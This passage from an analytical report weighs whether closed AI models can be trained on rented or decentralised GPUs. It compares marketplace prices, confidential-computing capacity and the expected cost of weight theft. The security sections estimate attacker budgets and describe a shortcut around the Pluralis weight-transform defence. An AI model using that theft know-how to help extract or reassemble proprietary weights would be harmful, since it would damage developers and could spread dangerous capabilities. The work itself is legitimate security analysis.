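| Akash | $2.73 | not listed | November 2026 |
| specialist clouds, completed rentals | $2.74 | not listed | 16 October 2026 |
| 34 providers, median advertised price | $3.53 | not listed | October 2026 |
| CoreWeave, on demand | $8.07 | not listed | undated |
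| CoreWeave, interruptible | $2.78 | not listed | undated |
| Azure, East US 2 | $6.98 | $6.98 | undated |
| Google, one-GPU machine | about $11 | about $12 | undated |
| Phala | not offered | $3.08 | undated |

Completed rentals from specialist clouds averaged $2.74, slightly less than Vast.ai's typical H100 price, so on this evidence the marketplace offers no discount. Marketplaces do look very cheap compared with the big clouds' list prices. Vast.ai's typical H100 costs 65% less than CoreWeave's on-demand H100, twice the discount that the 68% case requires, but large customers rarely pay list prices.

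Even the cheapest marketplace offers are above the $1.86 threshold. overfeed.news lists a slower version of the H100 from $1.99, and CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing* lists an H100 from $1.92. Neither price includes confidential mode. Phala's protected H100 costs $3.08, or $2.38 if the customer reserves it.

Newer chips look somewhat better for the outside provider. Phala charges $8.50 an hour for a confidential B300, with a one-month minimum, while CoreWeave's on-demand list price for an ordinary one is $18.80. Phala passes the test easily against that list price, but CoreWeave's interruptible B300s cost $5.40 an hour.

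Frontier developers can also have data centres built for them. In Epoch AI's plan for a ten-gigawatt cluster, 3.7 million of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs cost about $150 billion and the buildings about $90 billion. Over four years of constant use, that comes to about $1.87 per GPU-hour, plus about 22 cents for electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The typical price of a GB200 on the Vast.ai marketplace was $9.38 an hour in November. Interest, staff and idle time would raise the developer's cost, but it would have to more than quadruple to reach Vast.ai's price.

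Interruptible machines are the most likely source of a substantial discount. CostBench reports that on Vast.ai they cost at least 50% less than on-demand machines, because the owner may take them back at any time. Half of $2.84 is $1.42, which is below the threshold. A network that tolerates dropouts can use such machines, but a conventional training run would stop whenever one was taken back.

### How many cheap machines qualify

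Consumer cards are the cheapest to rent on marketplaces. An RTX 3090 typically rented for 20 cents an hour in November, 93% less than an H100. But a consumer card also does much less work per hour, so the saving is smaller for the same amount of work.

The RTX 4090, a newer consumer card, can do up to 165 trillion operations per second, according to GPU Hunt, which put its average price at 60 cents an hour in March 2026. An H100 can do about 990 trillion. The price of running 1,000 trillion operations per second for an hour is therefore

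- RTX 4090: $0.60 × 1,000 / 165 = $3.64
- H100: $2.84 × 1,000 / 990 = $2.87

At average prices, the consumer card is the more expensive of the two. It becomes much cheaper only near the bottom of the market. The lowest interruptible offer is 11 cents an hour, or about 66 cents for the same amount of computing. The largest savings come from owners whose cards would otherwise sit idle, since they might accept little more than the cost of electricity.

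Those cards cannot run confidential computing, which needs a recent data-centre or workstation GPU in a suitable server. A developer that requires this protection therefore gives up the cheapest machines, and most of the others belong to businesses that know what the hardware is worth.

Home computers can together supply a lot of computing, but very few would pass attestation. Epoch AI reports that Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about 40 times as many as Covenant-72B used.

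The November price data give a rough idea of how many GPUs on a marketplace could be protected. Vast.ai had 235 offers for GPUs with at least 32 GB of memory, and 63 of them were for models that support confidential mode: the H100, H200, B200, B300 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000. If every one of those 63 offers were for a full server of eight GPUs, they would total 504 GPUs, while the largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Some of the 63 would also have the wrong host processor, and some owners would be unwilling to change their settings. A developer might attract more machines by paying more, but it would then lose the discount.

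Large clouds don't publicly list much protected capacity either. Azure offers the ordinary H100 machine in 28 regions and the confidential one in four. Microsoft's *nccadsh100v5 series* lists one size, with a single GPU, and Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes a one-GPU machine available in three zones. Phala rents confidential H100s one or two at a time. One or two GPUs would suit a small model or one stage of a pipeline, but not a full copy of a 72B model. A frontier developer could presumably negotiate for much more.

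Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world's NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips together had the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. Every percentage in the next table is a guess.

| Chips that remain | Share kept | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| all three kinds | | 15.7 million |
| NVIDIA GPUs | 60% | 9.4 million |
| recent enough for confidential mode | 80% | 7.5 million |
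| owned outside the large clouds and AI companies | 10% | 750,000 |
| in a suitable server | 50% | 380,000 |
| idle for long periods and available | 20% | 75,000 |

The estimate of 75,000 H100s could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. That many H100s would sit in nearly 10,000 servers, but they are only a quarter of one very large data centre. Running for 100 days at 30% of peak speed, they could do about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Confidential computing would reduce that by 20%, and spreading the work across 10,000 sites would reduce it by a further factor of six. The result would be equivalent to a centralised run of 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute. That would be a large step up from Covenant-72B, but only if one developer could recruit nearly every suitable idle machine in the world.

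### What the hourly price leaves out

Attestation adds little to the cost of compute, because checks take seconds and Phala includes the necessary set-up in its prices. Losing a machine costs more. If a replacement needs an hour to start, pass attestation and download the model, and each departure also wastes ten minutes of unfinished work, the developer loses 70 minutes of machine time per departure. That is about 5% if machines stay for 24 hours on average.

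If machines stay for only four hours, the loss is 29%. The useful work left in the main example falls from 68% to 48%, and the break-even price drops to $1.32. Vast.ai's half-price interruptible H100s, at $1.42, would then cost more than a data centre for the same useful work.

The other costs depend on the size of the run and the number of providers. A run that needs 100 million H100-hours in a data centre costs $274 million at $2.74 an hour. If fifty vetted providers offered protected H100s at half that hourly price, which is generous given the prices above, the developer would need 147 million hours from them and pay $201 million.

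| Item | Assumption | Effect on savings |
|---|---|---|
| rental | half price, 68% useful work | +$73 million |
| restarts | 5% loss | −$11 million |
| site audits | 50 providers, four visits each at $50,000 | −$10 million |
| engineering | 20 people for a year at $500,000 | −$10 million |
| left before theft and insurance | | $42 million |

The saving could easily disappear. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people at every site around the clock. If the developer also had to pay for them, the 450 staff would cost $36 million a year at $80,000 each. And if training across many sites wasted a third of the compute instead of 15%, the rental saving would shrink to $17 million, less than the other costs.

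### The expected cost of theft

Let q be the extra chance of theft from using outside machines, and V what a theft would cost the developer. Write H for the hours the run needs in a data centre, s for the share of work that survives the losses, and F for audits, engineering and other fixed costs. Outside compute then saves money on average only if

d × H / s + F + q × V < D × H

V is the value of being the only one to have the model, which the developer loses in a theft. It isn't the same as the cost of training, because the developer still has the model afterward. Rivals can then sell the same model without paying for the research, failed experiments and data that went into it. Chrapek and colleagues write that breaches are becoming more costly as developers spend more on their models, but they don't estimate the loss.

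Suppose the model cost $2 billion to develop, including the final training run, and a theft would destroy half of that value, so V is $1 billion. If each of the fifty providers independently adds a 1% risk, q is 39% and the expected loss is $390 million, which is more than the data centre would have charged for the whole run.

To break even, the developer would have to keep q below 4.2%, because 4.2% of $1 billion equals the remaining $42 million. Each provider's risk would have to stay below about 0.09%, which would be very hard to verify.

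The result depends on how valuable the model is compared with the computing it uses. A developer that fine-tunes a public model for a narrow task may have little to lose, and can tolerate a larger risk. The developer of a frontier model has far more to lose, because the final run is only part of what it spent and a single file contains the benefit of all that spending. A stolen model could also harm people who have no connection with the developer, so a company that counts only its own losses would underestimate the harm from theft.

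Insurance doesn't remove this cost. An insurer that expects to pay out $50 million on average has to charge more than that, and would probably demand audits of its own. A policy could still save a small developer from bankruptcy, if any insurer were willing to price a risk with so little history.

### When power or chips are scarcer than money

Supporters of distributed training can reply that price doesn't matter when a developer can't get a data centre at all. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this to a surge in demand for AI services and to newly funded companies looking for GPUs. A developer that would lose $10 million a month in sales during a six-month wait for chips could pay up to $60 million extra for machines available now.

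However, a shortage affects outside machines too. Contract prices for H100s rose from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. In November, Vast.ai had only four offers for the standard data-centre version of the H100. Owners of eligible GPUs can see market prices, so they have little reason to sell cheaply when chips are scarce.

Electricity is a stronger reason to distribute training. According to Epoch AI, US requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also reluctant to promise several gigawatts to one customer, in case demand for AI falls. Smaller sites can use existing spare capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year.

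Epoch AI's plan for a ten-gigawatt cluster spreads it over 23 sites near gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. About 4,800 kilometres of fibre and the equipment to use it would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to use several sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

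The same developer or its contractors would own all 23 sites, so this argument supports distributing a closed model across buildings that the developer controls. It gives much weaker support for using strangers' machines. The 75,000 idle H100s in the estimate above would draw about 105 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. That is roughly a third of what the smallest of the 23 sites could supply.

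A shortage of GPUs is most likely to justify using outside machines when a start-up or university needs a few hundred GPUs soon and has no long-term cloud contract. Today's marketplaces could supply enough protected GPUs for a run of that size, and the model would probably be worth far less to a thief than a frontier model. The developer would still have to accept the risk of a physical attack.

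## Cases between a closed model and a released one

Some projects do not fit well into either of the main argument's two categories, which are models that must stay secret and models meant for release. A start-up that rents a few hundred protected GPUs may accept a risk of theft that would be reckless for a frontier developer. A model might also exist only in pieces, need secrecy for just a few months, use outside machines only for side jobs, or be worth stealing only to a business rival.

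### A model that nobody holds whole

Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, wants anyone to be able to join a training run and earn a share of the model's income. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) argues that volunteers alone will never supply enough computing for frontier models, so contributors need a way to profit. This requires keeping the finished model secret from the contributors themselves, because anyone who copied it could run it in a data centre more cheaply than the network could, and the others would lose their income.

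Pipeline training gives each contributor only one stage of the model, but a contributor trying to steal the model could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had collected every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence in which the network regularly transforms the weights, so that stages copied at different times don't fit together.

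| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 6 | 20 | × 120 |
| after doubling one and halving the other | 12 | 10 | × 120 |
| after multiplying and dividing by 5 | 60 | 2 | × 120 |

A thief who copied stage 1 at the start and stage 2 at the end would get 6 × 2 = 12 instead of 120. In a real model, the multiplier is a large random matrix. One stage applies it, the next stage applies its inverse, and both machines then delete it.

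In tests with GPT-2 models, applying a transform every 100 steps made training take only 1.6% longer and changed the final loss by at most 0.01. The researchers also joined mismatched layers of a Llama model with about a billion weights. The resulting model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

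A thief with a better method might need much less than 60%. Only one matrix is missing at each boundary between stages. In a model as wide as Pluralis-8B, each of these matrices has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, so the six missing matrices together have 157 million, under 2% of the model's weights. Someone who copied the stages late in training, when the weights change slowly, could keep the stages fixed and train only the missing matrices. The reported repairs involved retraining the joined model, so they don't show how much training this shortcut would need.

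The method also assumes that no attacker controls many machines at once. A machine sees the latest matrix before deleting it, so a dishonest owner can convert a stage from one period to the next. The thief therefore needs every stage within three consecutive periods. Suppose the thief owns a share *p* of the available machines, and the network runs *r* copies of each of *s* stages. The chance of seeing a particular stage within three periods is

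c = 1 − (1 − p)³ʳ

and the chance of collecting the whole model at some point during *t* periods is about

1 − (1 − cˢ)ᵗ⁻²

The table applies this to 10,000 available machines, seven stages, 16 copies of each stage and 600 periods. The numbers of stages and copies are similar to those of Pluralis-8B.

| Machines the thief owns | Chance of collecting every stage |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3 million |
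| 40 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 51% |
| 200 | nearly 100% |

These figures assume that the network reassigns machines at random every period. Long and colleagues suggest leaving machines where they are and making newcomers wait two periods, which would help a great deal. But a thief who controlled 2,000 of the 10,000 machines would still have about an 82% chance of holding all seven stages at once. Those stages would fit together, so the transforms would offer no protection.

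If the thief could find 2,000 consumer cards to rent at 20 cents an hour each, a 40-day run would cost $384,000, well within an SL3 attacker's $1 million budget. In a network of a few hundred machines, the same share would be a few dozen cards. The method therefore falls short of SL3 in a network anyone can join, and a state could afford to own most of the machines. The researchers tested the method only in simulations on a single machine, and didn't test attacks that use timing or other side channels.

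Pluralis doesn't seem to have used the transforms in a public run yet. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs, so a machine can't convert that average when the weights change. The GPT-2 tests used another optimiser, Muon, which avoids the problem. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists a larger run from September 2026, Pluralis-13B, but doesn't include the transforms among the system's research foundations.

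This design weakens the premise that a machine's owner can read the weights, because each owner can read only some of them. A defender of the premise can reply that two of seven stages already make up more than a quarter of the model, and RAND thought a quarter might provide dangerous capabilities. They can also object to the goal itself, because no single party could shut down such a model. Long (2024) acknowledges this in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, but expects openness and shared governance to reduce the overall risk. Long and colleagues add that nobody can use the weights for safety tests if nobody can inspect them.

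A developer of a closed model could avoid that second objection by running one of its own machines in every stage and saving all the stages at the same moment, which would give it a full copy. Pluralis-8B was close to this arrangement. According to Avraham and colleagues, Pluralis ran the first and last of the seven stages alone and kept machines in the other five, so contributors could have collected at most those five. Holding back the first and last stages may protect a closed model better than the transforms, because it works however many machines a thief enrols.

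### A model that will be released later

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It published them on 4 November, so for 12 days the model was closed but had a set date for the release of its weights.

A developer that plans to release its model loses much less from a theft. In the earlier fifty-provider example, using outside machines saved $42 million before counting losses from theft, and a theft cost the developer $1 billion. Suppose the developer instead plans to publish the model after three months and expects to earn $20 million a month until then from being the only seller. A theft would then cost it at most $60 million. With the same 39% chance of theft, the expected loss is about $23 million, which leaves a saving of $19 million.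 The fifty providers could therefore be worth using for this model, although they were far too risky for a permanently closed one.

Even if a developer never publishes its model, competitors' open models limit how long a stolen copy is valuable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. For each major open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of benchmarks.

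| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and matched what closed models had offered 93 days earlier. By then, a thief who had stolen a model of that quality in September would have had little advantage over someone who downloaded Kimi for free.

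Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private results may be a better guide to a model's usefulness on new problems. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Secrecy has to begin before a model goes on sale, so the time a developer spends on late training and testing adds to any of these figures.

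A short period of secrecy helps mainly by making a stolen copy less valuable. It doesn't make the hardware much safer, because extracting a signing key from a confidential server takes minutes, so a contributor has plenty of time even if the secret matters for only a week.

This plan can work even if all five premises are true, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a model is either secret or public. The conclusion still holds, because a model with a release date is meant for release. However, a developer who read the conclusion might wrongly infer that such a model needs no protection.

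A more serious problem is that the developer may finish training, discover that the model is very good at breaking into computers, and cancel the release. If contributors already have copies, the decision comes too late. A delay for safety testing is therefore very different from a delay to earn money, because testing may give the developer a reason to cancel. The developer should use outside machines on these terms only if it could tolerate the model becoming public on the day training ends.

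### Sending out only part of the work

Developing a closed model involves many jobs besides updating its weights, and some of them don't need the weights at all.

| Job for outside machines | Are the closed model's weights needed? | What the machines' owners can learn |
|---|---|---|
| writing training text with a public model | no | the prompts and the text |
| running test environments | no | the tasks and the closed model's actions |
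| training small experimental models | no | the small models and much of the recipe |
| writing answers for reinforcement learning | yes, in a recent version | the weights |

A test environment is a program in which a model tries to complete a task, such as fixing a software bug. The model can stay on the developer's computers and send commands to the environment, which runs them and returns the results. These environments often run on CPUs, so moving them elsewhere may do little to relieve a developer's shortage of GPUs.

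The commands the model sends to outside machines still reveal information about it. If those machines ran ten million tasks and received 5,000 tokens from the model for each, their owners could collect 50 billion tokens of its output, and someone could train another model to imitate that output. Long and colleagues cite earlier research that copied translation systems in this way. A developer that sells access to its model already takes this risk with customers, but it can limit how much each customer sees. It could likewise divide the tasks among many owners and run the most revealing ones on its own machines.

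Small experimental models are sensitive even though their weights may be nearly worthless, because developers train them to choose methods for the large model. A contributor who watched hundreds of these experiments could learn which ideas the developer was testing and which had failed, information that even a stolen copy of the final model wouldn't reveal. Routine experiments with published methods are safer to run on contributors' computers.

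If secrecy didn't matter, sampling answers for reinforcement learning would be the part of training best suited to outside machines. But a machine has to run the model to generate answers, which exposes the weights to theft. Sending it a version from a few training steps earlier, or one with the weights rounded to four bits, doesn't solve this, because a thief could still use either copy. Confidential hardware would be open to the same physical attacks as during pretraining.

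Even the main training run includes a job that needs no weights. In Pluralis-8B, programs called trainers chose the text, carried activations from each stage to the next, and carried gradients back, all without a GPU. However, a trainer sees the text and everything that enters and leaves each stage, which could help whoever runs it build imitations of the stages. A trainer also does almost none of the arithmetic, so a developer would save little by moving it to someone else's machine.

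The total saving depends on how much work the developer can send out. If 30% of its computing doesn't need the closed weights, and outside machines can do that part for 30% less, the developer saves 9% overall. These jobs may not need confidential computing, so they could run on cheap consumer cards that can't pass attestation.

This arrangement avoids the first premise, that training needs readable weights wherever the arithmetic happens. Strictly speaking, the outside machines aren't training the closed model, so the argument never ruled this arrangement out. But it still lets a developer use untrusted machines to help develop a closed model without exposing the model to them.

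### A valuable model with little potential for misuse

Some models are worth money but would hardly help anyone cause harm. Examples might be a model that reads invoices or one that predicts when factory machines will break down. If such a model were stolen, the developer would lose sales but probably nobody else would be hurt, so the developer can reasonably decide how much risk to accept. It has little reason to prepare for theft by a foreign intelligence service, and SL2 or SL3 may be enough.

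The law also protects an invoice reader better than a frontier model. A thief who wants to make money from an invoice reader has to sell it to businesses, where the original developer may notice and sue, whereas an intelligence agency can use a stolen frontier model in secret.

This case weakens the premise that hardware protection fails, because whether it fails depends on who is attacking. But choosing SL2 doesn't make anonymous contributors safe, because someone with an SL2 attacker's skills and budget could plausibly break into a confidential server that they own. The developer would be relying on contributors to decide that the model isn't worth the effort. It would have better reasons for confidence if the servers were guarded and hosted by an identified company under contract, and it could then plausibly aim for SL3.

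Outside machines may not be worthwhile even for a low-value model, because a small training run saves less money. Suppose a run needs 200,000 H100-hours, which would cost $548,000 in a data centre at $2.74 an hour. A vetted host offers protected H100s at $1.80 an hour, cheaper than the protected machines priced earlier. If confidential computing wastes 20% of the work, the developer needs 250,000 hours and pays $450,000, saving $98,000.

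If a theft would cost $5 million and the host adds a 1% risk, the expected loss is $50,000. The developer still gains $48,000, minus the cost of any audits. With three such hosts, the expected loss rises to about $150,000, which exceeds the saving even before counting the cost of training across several sites. A small developer should therefore usually prefer one good host to a network. If it starts from a public model and only a small adapter has to stay secret, multiparty computation may also be affordable because the job is so small.

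Critics of this approach can say that developers are poor judges of how their models could be misused. A drug company might train a model to recognise toxic molecules so that its chemists can avoid them, and someone else might use it to search for poisons. General-purpose language models are even harder to classify, because their abilities may become clear only after training, when the outside machines have already held the weights. The case for lighter protection is strongest when the model does one narrow task and its training data contain little that could teach it anything dangerous.
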